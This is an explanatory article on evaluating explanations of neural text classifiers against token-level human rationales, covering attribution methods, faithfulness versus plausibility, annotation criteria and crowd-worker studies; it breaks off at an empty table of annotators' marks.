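# Evaluating explanations of neural text classifiers with token-level human rationales

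## What a rationale is and what it is compared with

In natural language processing, a rationale is the part of a text that supports a decision about it. For example, a person might read a film review labelled "positive" and highlight the words that justify the label. If they mark individual tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, the result is a token-level rationale. Researchers collect such highlights for hundreds or thousands of texts and call the marked tokens the gold rationale. They compare it with an explanation, which is the set of tokens, or the importance scores over tokens, that a procedure gives as the reason for a model's prediction. A gold rationale records why people think the correct label fits the text, while an explanation is a claim about what made a particular model predict its label, whether or not that label is correct.

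Take an invented one-sentence review with the label positive:

> The plot drags , but the acting is superb and the music is lovely .

It has 15 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. People and explanation methods may pick different words from it.

### What happens inside a text classifier

A text classifier gives a text a probability for each label on a fixed list, here positive and negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the steps in a typical neural classifier. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. An encoder, itself a neural network, then processes the vectors in order and computes a new vector for every position. The model adds these up into a single vector for the whole text, usually weighting some positions more than others, and a last layer turns that vector into probabilities.

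The reasons would be easy to read off a simple linear classifier, because each word has one coefficient and contributes that much to the score. In the encoder, the vector computed at the position of "superb" also carries information about "acting", "but" and "drags", and no single parameter holds what "superb" contributed to this review's score. Even someone who can print every number in the model therefore can't read off each word's contribution.

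### How methods produce an explanation

The oldest approach treats a token as important if its gradient is large. The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when the input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this approach can fail, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the approach assigns x no importance, even though moving x from 0 to 2 is the only thing that changed the output. Neural networks also have flat regions like this one.

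Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (for text, vectors of zeros) and collects the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x. For a model F, the score of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the predictions on the real input and on the baseline. A token's score is usually the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its vector. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

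Attributions that add up correctly can still divide the credit differently. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its family with certain desirable properties, but other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn provide four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a defined class.

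Attention weights need no extra computation, because many classifiers already assign each position a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and use them when adding the encoder's vectors together. Jain and Wallace tested on several tasks whether a large weight means that a word mattered to the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that does not mix neighbouring words, which suggests that mixing is a large part of the reason for the low correlation. When an encoder mixes words, the vector at each position already contains information from the whole sentence, so its weight does not apply to one word alone. In one negative review, the trained model attended mostly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace constructed other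 weights that favoured "was" without changing the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so it compared the model with something the model would not produce. They trained complete alternative models instead. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts that they could still find alternative weights in this stricter setting, so attention is at best sometimes a true account. The debate mostly concerned small recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the architecture behind most later language models, have many attention mechanisms, so getting one score per token requires choosing which to use.

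Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any model without using its internals. LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and records the classifier's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting the number of words so that the result is readable. The fitted coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the classifier's behaviour only near this one text. If that behaviour is strongly non-linear even there, no linear model will capture it, though Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can still measure how poorly the model fits.

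The last approach builds the explanation into the model. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), a generator network decides which words to keep, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Training minimises the prediction error plus penalties on the number of words kept and the number of switches between keeping and dropping, so that the selection is short and made up of phrases. The two networks learn together from the labels, without human rationales. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) still presents this pair of networks as the typical framework.

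In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) regard such selections as faithful by construction, since the second network received only the selected words. That seems right for the second network but too strong for the whole system. The generator read the entire text, and its choice of words is as hard to explain as an ordinary classifier's prediction.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Work with human rationales uses a narrower version of plausibility, which is how well the explanation agrees with the words people regard as the reason for the label.

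A classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They trained it to tell messages in a newsgroup on atheism from messages in one on Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. (It was a support vector machine, which is not a neural model, but the same distinction applies to neural models.) For one message, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the prediction. These words come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so it was a useful predictor of the label. LIME's explanation is implausible but, as far as its approximation holds, faithful. If a second method highlighted "God" and "belief" in the same message, readers would accept those words as the reason for the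 label, but the explanation would be a false account of this classifier.

The false account is the more dangerous one because people are unlikely to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe how easily such explanations arise when a component is trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce what people would write, which may have nothing to do with the model.

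Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules about human rationales from this. People should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. And a test of faithfulness should not use human gold labels, because it has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. So high overlap with the gold rationale is evidence of plausibility, and faithfulness needs separate tests on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody should expect perfect results from those tests. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be some input on which it doesn't match the model. They call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment.

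### How human rationales became a yardstick

The first rationales were collected to improve classifiers, not to evaluate explanations. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted classifiers to learn from fewer examples. One annotator highlighted the phrases that supported each label in 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine per review. The researchers then made extra training examples from every review by deleting a highlighted phrase, and required the classifier to be less sure of the label without it. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The guidelines told annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim the plot summary. Incomplete marks are suitable for training, but they are a flawed standard for evaluating explanations, because a method can lose points for picking a word that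 supports the label but that the annotator left unmarked. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight, again to help classifiers learn.

Lei and colleagues had a model produce the rationales and used human marks to test them. Each rationale had to be short and lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. The test data were 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer, such as appearance or smell. For appearance, 96% of the words selected by the best generator were in the right sentences, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention. This test is lenient because a generator that picked "the" and "of" from the right sentences would score as well as one that picked the informative adjectives.

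A short extract can suffice for the prediction and still explain nothing, as Yu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. A generator could keep only the first word of a text when the label is negative and only the last word when it is positive. The second network could then learn this code and predict the label perfectly from a single word, while all the real evidence remained in the words the generator dropped. Yu and colleagues therefore required that the unselected words leave the label clearly more uncertain than the selected ones do. To enforce this, they added a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the generator to make it fail. On a review of a cloudy, unappealing beer, Lei's model had selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no", while the new model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty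 gross" and "no lacing".

Researchers had been testing their methods on different data with different measures, so nobody could compare the results. DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven existing English datasets with human rationales into one benchmark, ERASER, whose conference version appeared in 2020.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average tokens per document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
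| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | which option answers a common-sense question | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

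The Movie Reviews dataset uses the reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. Those annotations were incomplete by design, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive new ones for the test portion, and for parts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference. They measured agreement with human annotations separately from faithfulness, and chose not to rank systems by a single number.

Much of this material is too coarse for judging single words. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, class only e-SNLI among the seven as marked word by word; in the others, people marked longer snippets or whole sentences. Their own benchmark, built at Baidu, has token-level rationales for three tasks in both English and Chinese: sentiment analysis, judging whether two sentences mean the same, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Each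 task has about 2,000 items in each language, and each item pairs an original text with a slightly altered version. The annotators were shown the correct answer and marked the tokens that support it, whether or not any model would get that text right. They aimed for rationales that are sufficient, compact and comprehensive. According to Wang and colleagues, none of the twelve earlier datasets they reviewed had achieved all three. They used the benchmark to score integrated gradients, attention weights and LIME on three neural models.

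## Deciding what annotators should mark: sufficient, compact and comprehensive

Two careful annotators can both follow an instruction such as "mark the words that support the label" and still mark different words. In the review "The plot drags , but the acting is superb and the music is lovely .", one might mark only "superb", and the other might mark everything after "but". An explanation consisting of the single word "superb" would match the first gold rationale perfectly and the second badly, only because the annotators made different choices. Dataset builders therefore have to decide beforehand what the marked tokens must achieve.

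### Three criteria and how to check them

Wang and colleagues require a rationale to be sufficient, compact and comprehensive. An annotator can check each criterion by hiding part of the text and reading what is left.

A rationale is sufficient if people can reach the correct label from the marked tokens alone. Annotators check this by hiding all the other tokens. For example, "acting superb" is enough to label a review positive, but "acting music" is not.

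A rationale is compact if all of its tokens are needed. To check this, the annotator removes the marked tokens one at a time, and every removal should either change the label or make it difficult to reach. In the rationale "acting is superb", the word "is" is not needed, because "acting superb" leads to the label just as easily.

A rationale is comprehensive if the unmarked tokens do not imply the label, meaning the annotator has marked all the evidence for it. To check this, the annotator hides the marked tokens and reads the rest. If only "acting" and "superb" are hidden, the rest still contains "the music is lovely", so those two marks are not comprehensive.

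*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, traces sufficiency and compactness to Lei and colleagues and comprehensiveness to Yu and colleagues. Both groups applied the criteria to rationales selected by a model. Wang and colleagues turned the criteria into judgements that people make. They also made compactness stricter, since the short, coherent phrases that Lei and colleagues asked for can easily contain an unnecessary word.

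Sufficiency depends on what readers already know, because they judge whether a rationale is sufficient. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *DuTrust*, an earlier Chinese sentiment dataset from the same group at Baidu. A comment that a shop has a full range of green plants and flowers is labelled positive. When flies and mosquitoes replace the plants and flowers, the label becomes negative. The gold rationale for the altered comment consists of the words for the insects and their variety. None of these words expresses a sentiment, but they are sufficient for anyone who knows that people don't want flies in a shop.

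### Why one highlight is not enough

The example review has two separate reasons for its label, so compactness and comprehensiveness conflict. Marking "acting" and "superb" is sufficient and arguably compact, but it leaves out the music. If the annotator also marks "music" and "lovely", the marks are comprehensive, because the unmarked tokens, "The plot drags , but the is and the is .", no longer support a positive label. But the marks are no longer compact, because the annotator could remove "lovely" and still reach the label from "acting superb".

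The same thing happens in any text with two pieces of evidence that are each enough alone. A highlight of all the evidence includes both pieces, and removing a token from one leaves the other intact, so no single token is necessary. Annotators can't fix this by being more careful as long as the rationale is one undivided highlight.

Wang and colleagues solve the problem by dividing the marks into rationale sets. Their annotators first mark every critical token, which takes care of comprehensiveness. They then sort the tokens into groups, each of which has to support the label independently and contain nothing superfluous. The example review gets two sets:

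- A = {acting, superb}
- B = {music, lovely}

The annotator now checks sufficiency and compactness for each set separately, and comprehensiveness for all the sets together. The annotators found three sets in one film review from the benchmark that praises "fresh dialogue, energetic music, and good-natured spunk".

The three criteria alone do not determine this division. Treated only as lists of words, {acting, lovely} supports a positive label as well as A does, and {music, superb} supports it as well as B does. An annotator pairs "acting" with "superb" because "superb" describes the acting in the sentence, so the division also depends on an ordinary understanding of the text.

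Wiegreffe and Marasović question whether a rationale needs to be comprehensive. Suppose the word "great" occurs twice in a review and an annotator highlights it once. That highlight is still a valid justification of the label, so they conclude that a good highlight must be sufficient but need not be comprehensive. They still give a practical reason for collecting comprehensive rationales. With incomplete marks, like those of Zaidan and colleagues, a method that reports everything the model used would lose points for highlighting the other "great". Rationale sets accommodate both points, since each occurrence can form its own set and either one counts as a full justification.

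### How strict compactness should be

Sets A and B do not clearly pass the compactness check, although they look natural. If the annotator removes "acting" from A, "superb" is left, and most people would call a review positive based on that word alone. The same is true of "lovely" if "music" is removed from B. Under a strict reading of the check, the sets would shrink to {superb} and {lovely}.

The nouns can be kept only under the second half of the definition, which allows a token if removing it makes the label difficult to reach. Removing the nouns arguably does this, because "superb" could describe the cinema's seats or an earlier film by the same director. A reader who knows that the acting is superb can be more confident that the film is being praised. But the task is only to choose between positive and negative, and the reader rarely needs to know what the praise is for. Whether to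 keep the nouns depends on how much difficulty is enough, which is a matter of judgement.

Some tokens clearly belong in the rationale. *DuTrust* includes a comment that a bookshop has many kinds of books but an incomplete selection. The gold rationale is equivalent to "books not complete", and it must include "not" because removing that word reverses the sentiment.

That rationale also includes the noun, as do most of the others printed in *DuTrust*, such as "environment is good" and "company is good". (The Chinese phrases have no verb corresponding to "is".) The annotators left out words for "very" and "really". They usually marked the thing under discussion together with the opinion of it, as in A and B. They had an additional reason to do so, because *DuTrust* required rationales to be understandable, meaning clear and coherent to a human reader. The 2022 benchmark has comprehensiveness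 as its third criterion instead. "Acting superb" is easier to understand than "superb", but without the older criterion, difficulty is the only justification for including the noun.

The choice has a large effect on short texts. The example review has four gold tokens under the lenient reading and two under the strict one, so an explanation that picks only "superb" misses half of set A under the lenient reading but matches its set exactly under the strict one. The definition allows both readings, so the guidelines have to include examples that show which one to use. The lenient reading, which keeps A and B as they stand, is closer to what the Baidu annotators did.

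### Counter-evidence and "but"

The review's opening, "The plot drags", is evidence for the negative label, and under all three checks it stays out of the gold rationale. Adding "plot" and "drags" to set A makes the positive label harder to infer, removing them again does no harm, and leaving them unmarked omits no evidence for the positive label.

"But" is a harder case, because a reader who weighs the two halves of the sentence against each other does use it. "The acting is superb and the music is lovely, but the plot drags" has nearly the same words, and many people would find it less favourable. However, the sufficiency check hides "plot" and "drags", which leaves "but" with nothing to contrast. The annotator can remove "but" from {but, acting, superb} without changing the label, so that set is not compact.

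The published examples follow the same logic. In *DuTrust*, a comment labelled negative says that a photo shop has a good location but terrible service. The annotators marked only the words for "attitude bad", leaving out the good location and the "but". For a comment about a hotel with a pleasant environment, a mediocre room and a fake hot spring, they marked two sets of words, one for the room and one for the spring.

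A rationale of this kind marks the evidence for the correct sentiment but omits whatever makes that sentiment outweigh the other. Testing for sufficiency can't reveal the omission, because "plot drags" is also sufficient, though for the wrong label. Annotators avoid marking "plot drags" only because they know the correct label before they start. In *DuTrust*, about a third of the texts (1,004 of 3,004) contain both positive and negative statements, and models are meant to recognise which sentiment is the main one. If a model does this by relying on "but", a faithful explanation will include "but", and comparison with the gold rationale will count that word as a mistake.

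Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting contrastive explanations, which justify why a text has one label instead of another. "But" and "plot drags" would belong in such an explanation. For ordinary highlights, the consistent choice is to leave them out and to remember when interpreting the scores that the gold rationale omits words that settle a conflict.

### Earlier datasets by criterion

Besides the seven datasets in ERASER, Wang and colleagues reviewed Hummingbird (text style), HateXplain (hate speech), WikiQA and HotpotQA (question answering), and SciFact (checking scientific claims). In the table, "key words only" means annotators marked important words but too few for a reader to work out the label, and "not mentioned" means the dataset's own paper does not discuss the property.

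| Dataset | Unit marked | Sufficient | Compact | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | word | no | yes | no |
| Hummingbird | word | key words only | no | not mentioned |
| HateXplain | word | key words only | not mentioned | yes |
| Movie Reviews | snippet | yes | no | no |
| CoS-E | snippet | key words only | no | yes |
| Evidence Inference | snippet | yes | no | no |
| BoolQ | snippet | yes | no | yes |
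| WikiQA | sentence | yes | no | not mentioned |
| MultiRC | sentence | yes | no | yes |
| HotpotQA | sentence | yes | no | yes |
| FEVER | sentence | yes | no | not mentioned |
| SciFact | sentence | yes | no | not mentioned |
| Wang and colleagues | word | yes | yes | yes |

Which criteria a dataset can meet depends largely on whether annotators mark sentences or words. Every dataset marked in sentences is sufficient, but none is compact, because a whole sentence almost always contains words a reader doesn't need. None of the three earlier word-level datasets is fully sufficient. Annotators can easily pick out single words, but they may leave out the words that connect them.

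Even the unit of annotation can be a matter of interpretation. Wang and colleagues class the marks in Movie Reviews as snippets, while Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, class them as tokens. Both labels are reasonable, because annotators could highlight any stretch of text, however short, but the highlights in the training portion average 7.7 tokens, according to DeYoung and colleagues.

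Researchers disagree more about comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues list e-SNLI as comprehensive by default, or "more or less" so. Carton and colleagues agree, because the texts are short and annotators were told to identify all relevant tokens. Wang and colleagues mark it as not comprehensive, as Wiegreffe and Marasović had earlier concluded from the annotation rules. DeYoung and colleagues consider FEVER comprehensive, but Carton and colleagues don't, because each rationale is a single continuous passage and may not cover everything relevant. Carton and colleagues list MultiRC as comprehensive when they describe their data but as non-comprehensive when they discuss their results.

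Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers should not try to infer whether rationales are comprehensive from a general description of how a dataset was made. Published papers usually paraphrase their instructions in different ways, saying that annotators marked words "justifying" or "indicating" the label, or words that were "essential" or "relevant". Camburu's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the marks in e-SNLI as the words that annotators considered essential for the label. An annotator looking for essential words will mark few, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that e-SNLI is the only compact earlier dataset. An annotator looking for all relevant words, as in Carton and colleagues' description, will mark more. Wiegreffe and Marasović ask dataset creators to publish the instructions word for word or to show the annotation interface.

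Figures from DeYoung and colleagues suggest how much instructions can affect the amount of text annotators mark. In the validation portion of Movie Reviews, the original marks cover 7.45% of the text and the exhaustive ones 19.10%. In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. The exhaustive figures come from smaller samples (50 reviews compared with 150, and 101 medical questions compared with 972), so some of the difference may be due to the choice of texts, but an increase by a factor of two and a half to three is hard to explain that way. For the medical articles, annotators marked about five passages per question instead of one or two, and the passages were no longer than before. In the film reviews, they marked both more passages and longer ones.

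Some datasets now contain both kinds of marks, so a single yes or no can mislead. Wang and colleagues' table lists "no" for Movie Reviews, although its test portion has exhaustive rationales, and "yes" for BoolQ, although DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales for only 199 of its documents. Users of these datasets need to know which set of annotations they have.

### Labels that rest on an absence

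All three criteria depend on the text containing the reasons for its label, and for some labels it doesn't. WikiAttack is a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled by whether they contain a personal attack, and 1,049 of them have human rationales. The annotators' task was to highlight the attacks. Carton and colleagues report that the annotators marked 35% of the tokens on average in comments labelled as attacks. In the other comments, the annotators marked less than 5%, because a harmless comment has no attack to highlight.

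No other way of marking a harmless comment would have met all three criteria. If annotators marked nothing, readers would have no basis for inferring the label. Marking a few harmless words wouldn't show that the rest of the comment is harmless. Marking the entire comment would be sufficient and comprehensive, but not compact, because annotators could remove any single word without changing the label.

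Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a similar problem. In these pairs, the second sentence (the hypothesis) neither follows from the first (the premise) nor contradicts it. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example with the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk". The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running or a sidewalk. The annotator marked words in the hypothesis about running on the sidewalk, but someone who sees only those words can't tell that the premise lacks them.

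Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), who built *e-SNLI*, gave annotators different rules for the three labels:

| Label | What annotators had to mark |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment | at least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | at least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis |
| Neutral | at least one word in the hypothesis and none in the premise |

The ban on marking premise words in neutral pairs was meant to stress that the relation runs in one direction, and to stop annotators from confusing the two sentences. Camburu's thesis adds that contradiction pairs need a mark in both sentences because contradiction is usually symmetrical. It also says the rules helped to filter out incorrect answers.

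Carton and colleagues found that annotators marked about 16% of the tokens in neutral pairs and close to 40% in entailment pairs. They interpret the low figure as another case of evidence through absence, which partly explains it, but the annotation rules would have produced a gap anyway. Annotators could not mark any of the premise in neutral pairs. For entailment, they also had to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise, whereas a single piece of evidence was enough for the other two labels. Camburu and colleagues in effect asked for nearly comprehensive rationales for entailment but not for the other labels, so any single judgement of how comprehensive the dataset's rationales are will be wrong for some of them.

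Annotators marked words in the neutral examples only as a step towards writing an explanation in their own words, where they could simply say that the premise does not mention running. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise dataset creators to ask first whether highlighting can explain a label. If it can't, they may have to drop the label, as DeYoung and colleagues did when they removed the claims labelled "Not Enough Info" from their version of FEVER.

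This difficulty mostly does not arise with positive and negative reviews, because their writers state what they liked or disliked. But it does arise in the reading comprehension part of the benchmark from Wang and colleagues. They selected 500 questions per language that the passage does not answer, and their three criteria give no guidance on which tokens would show that an answer is missing.

### How much of a text the rationale covers

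The rationale ratio is the share of a text's tokens that belong to its gold rationale. Wang and colleagues report the average ratio and the average number of rationale sets for each task.

| Task | English: ratio | English: sets | Chinese: ratio | Chinese: sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment analysis | 20.1% | 2.1 | 27.6% | 1.4 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 50.4% | 1.0 | 66.6% | 1.0 |
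| Reading comprehension | 10.4% | 1.0 | 9.8% | 1.0 |

Sentiment is the only task with more than one set on average. Reviewers tend to give several reasons for their opinion, and each is often enough to reveal it. The example review has two sets, which is typical of the English data. The lower number in Chinese may not be due to the language, since the English texts are film reviews, while the Chinese ones come from the logs of a public sentiment analysis service. *DuTrust*, which drew on similar logs, has nearly the same figures, 29.0% and 1.4 sets. It already asked annotators to mark every explanation and sort them into sets, though only the later benchmark listed comprehensiveness as a criterion.

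In the similarity task, at least half of all tokens are gold. One English pair is "Is there a reason why we should travel alone?" and "What are some reasons to travel alone?". To see that they mean the same thing, a reader has to match the reasons, the travelling and the being alone across both sentences. If "alone" were missing from one of them, they would no longer match. Because the evidence consists of many words that are useful only in combination, the ratio of gold tokens is high and there is only one set of them.

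Reading comprehension also has one set of tokens, but it is small because the passage is long and the answer usually depends on a few words in one place. Carton and colleagues give a ratio of 22.9% for MultiRC, where annotators marked whole sentences. The passages differ, so the comparison is rough, but the average MultiRC rationale has about 70 tokens, and many of them must be included only because they share a sentence with the evidence.

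The difference between sentiment and the other tasks also appears in model predictions. Carton and colleagues removed random tokens from human rationales and recorded how a model's predictions changed. The rationales contained much redundancy in the three datasets where the model classifies a single text, two of which are film reviews, whereas the tokens depended more on each other in the three where it relates one text to another.

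When a text has several sets, the ratio could count one set or all of them. In the example review, each set covers 2 of the 15 tokens, about 13%, and the two together cover 4, about 27%. Wang and colleagues do not specify which count they used for their sentiment figures. This matters because they use the average ratio to decide how many tokens each explanation method may select. A method limited to 13% could pick two words from this review, enough for one complete set, while a method allowed 27% could pick four. If those four were exactly the gold tokens, two would lie outside whichever set they were compared with.

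## Running the annotation and combining several annotators' marks

Annotators who have read the same definition of compactness can still disagree about whether to mark "acting" along with "superb". A dataset project therefore needs a way to find and fix bad marks. If several people mark the same text, it also needs a rule for combining their marks into one gold rationale. Wang and colleagues had a small trained team revise each rationale until the reviewers approved it. Other projects collect marks from crowd workers who work independently, then combine the marks by voting or averaging.

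### Marking, rating and repairing

For each task, two university language students did the marking, and the same three senior annotators reviewed the work for all tasks. The senior annotators were full-time employees with long experience annotating language data. Wang and colleagues trained everyone several times beforehand and held meetings during the work to discuss common mistakes and settle disputes.

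A student first marks a text and sorts the marked tokens into rationale sets. The three senior annotators then rate the result:

| Criterion | What they rate | Scale | Average needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | each set | 1 cannot support the label, 2 not sure, 3 can support it | 3.0 |
| Compact | each set | 1 has redundant tokens, 2 has distracting tokens, 3 not sure, 4 concise | 3.6 |
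| Comprehensive | all sets together | 1 no, 2 not sure, 3 yes | 2.6 |

Wang and colleagues describe these thresholds as requiring the top rating from at least two-thirds of the raters, with fewer than a third unsure. With three raters and one set, the actual requirements differ slightly from that description. An average of 3.0 for sufficiency is possible only if all three raters give the top rating. For the other two criteria, a rationale passes with two top ratings and one "not sure", but fails with anything worse.

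Suppose a student marks "acting is superb" as a set in the example review. Two raters find it concise and give it 4, while the third objects to the unnecessary "is" and gives it 1. The average of 3.0 is below the 3.6 threshold, so the text goes back to the student, who removes "is" from the set, and the raters score it again. If a rationale still fails after three rounds, the team drops the text.

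The work took about a month and a half per task and cost about 15.5 RMB per item, or roughly 31,000 RMB for 2,000 items.

### What the reviewers could not check

Reviewers can easily spot a superfluous "is" or a missing "music" in a finished proposal, but they are less likely to notice that another careful person would have marked different tokens. A rater who sees {acting, superb} will probably approve it, and might equally have approved {superb}. Measuring how often people choose the same tokens would require two annotators to mark the same texts independently. Wang and colleagues report no such agreement figure, and they list the evaluation of human rationales among the open problems. Having the same three people rate everything keeps the standard consistent, but any habits they share will affect every task.

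Dropping texts after three failures makes the benchmark easier, because the texts that fail are probably those where the evidence is spread out or where readers see different reasons for the label. Wang and colleagues don't report how many they dropped, and the number can't be worked out from the final dataset sizes. English reading comprehension started with 2,000 items and ended with 1,969 pairs of an original and an altered text. Every original was supposed to have at least one altered version, so at least 31 originals must have been dropped, though not necessarily for failing three times. The other five datasets ended up larger than they began because some originals have several altered versions. Before the marking began, annotators had also removed texts with offensive content or discussions of politics, violence or drug abuse, subjects on which readers might well disagree.

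*X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech benchmark, also uses repeated rounds, but three annotators mark every post, so their agreement can be measured. Agreement was between 61% and 80% in the first rounds and rose when the annotators marked the data again after guidance sessions. The first-round figures are the better guide to how far independent readers agree, since the later ones partly reflect how well the annotators had learned to mark alike.

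### Crowd workers

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed price per item, so they have a reason to hurry. They also can't ask a colleague what an instruction means. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the choice of workers and the wording of the task affect the marks. They selected 100 sentences from film reviews in SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and 100 common-sense questions from CoS-E, all with correct and unambiguous labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each text with its label and marked the important words. Three workers marked each text, and each earned 0.08 US dollars per text.

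The first experiment compared workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that clients had accepted. Chiang and Lee expected a text to take about 40 seconds. On CoS-E, workers with a rate above 80% averaged 22 seconds, those above 90% averaged 30, and those above 95% averaged 52. On SST-2, the group with the loosest requirement was the slowest, averaging 71 seconds, though about a third of these workers spent less than 30 seconds and another third more than 90.

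The instructions warned that submissions with no marked words would be rejected, but about 17% of the CoS-E submissions from workers with approval rates above 80% had none, compared with about 1.7% from workers with rates above 95%. At all three approval-rate levels, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word, missed obviously important words, or marked words such as "the" apparently at random. Some workers with the platform's "master" qualification did the same. The experiment shows that filtering by approval rate is not enough, but Chiang and Lee do not count these bad annotations, so it does not show how much bad work gets through.

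For the second experiment, they hand-picked reliable workers using a trial task and then varied the instructions. Four versions asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth asked workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the label. The last two again asked for parts that support the label but added four examples, which showed minimal marks in one version and longer, complete phrases in the other.

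| Instruction | SST-2: words marked | SST-2: stop words among them | CoS-E: words marked | CoS-E: stop words among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words that are critical | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts that are critical | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
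| Examples of minimal marks | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Examples of longer phrases | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

Stop words are common words such as "the" and "is". In a text of 15 tokens, like the example review, 21% is about three words and 45% is nearly seven. The removal question produced the shortest marks on both datasets and the highest agreement between workers on SST-2. Examples were less effective. Workers who saw minimal marks marked less than those who saw long phrases, but slightly more than workers given the same instruction without examples. Choosing between "support" and "critical" had no consistent effect. Most findings about agreement did not hold on CoS-E, where agreement was already higher.

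Such differences can change which explanation method looks best. Chiang and Lee trained a BERT classifier, a kind of transformer, on SST-2 and compared five explanation methods with each set of marks. Integrated gradients agreed with the human marks at a Cohen's kappa (explained below) of 0.47 for the removal question and 0.34 for the examples of long phrases, while the plain gradient stayed between 0.39 and 0.42. Integrated gradients ranked first among the five methods under the removal question but third when workers marked "words that support" the label. The evidence comes from one model and 100 sentences, and for each sentence Chiang and Lee counted only the annotator who agreed most with the method, which raises all the scores. Still, only the human marks differed between these comparisons.

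Larger projects do more to screen their workers, though not always for the skill they need. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected marks for posts from Twitter and Gab. They required workers to have an approval rate of 95% and 5,000 accepted tasks, then ran a pilot in which 621 workers labelled 20 posts each, and kept 253 of the workers. The pilot tested whether workers could classify a post and identify the group it targeted, but it did not include highlighting.

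### Measuring agreement on tokens

Suppose three people mark the example review independently, each with a different idea of the task:

| Annotator | Marked tokens |
| --- | --- |
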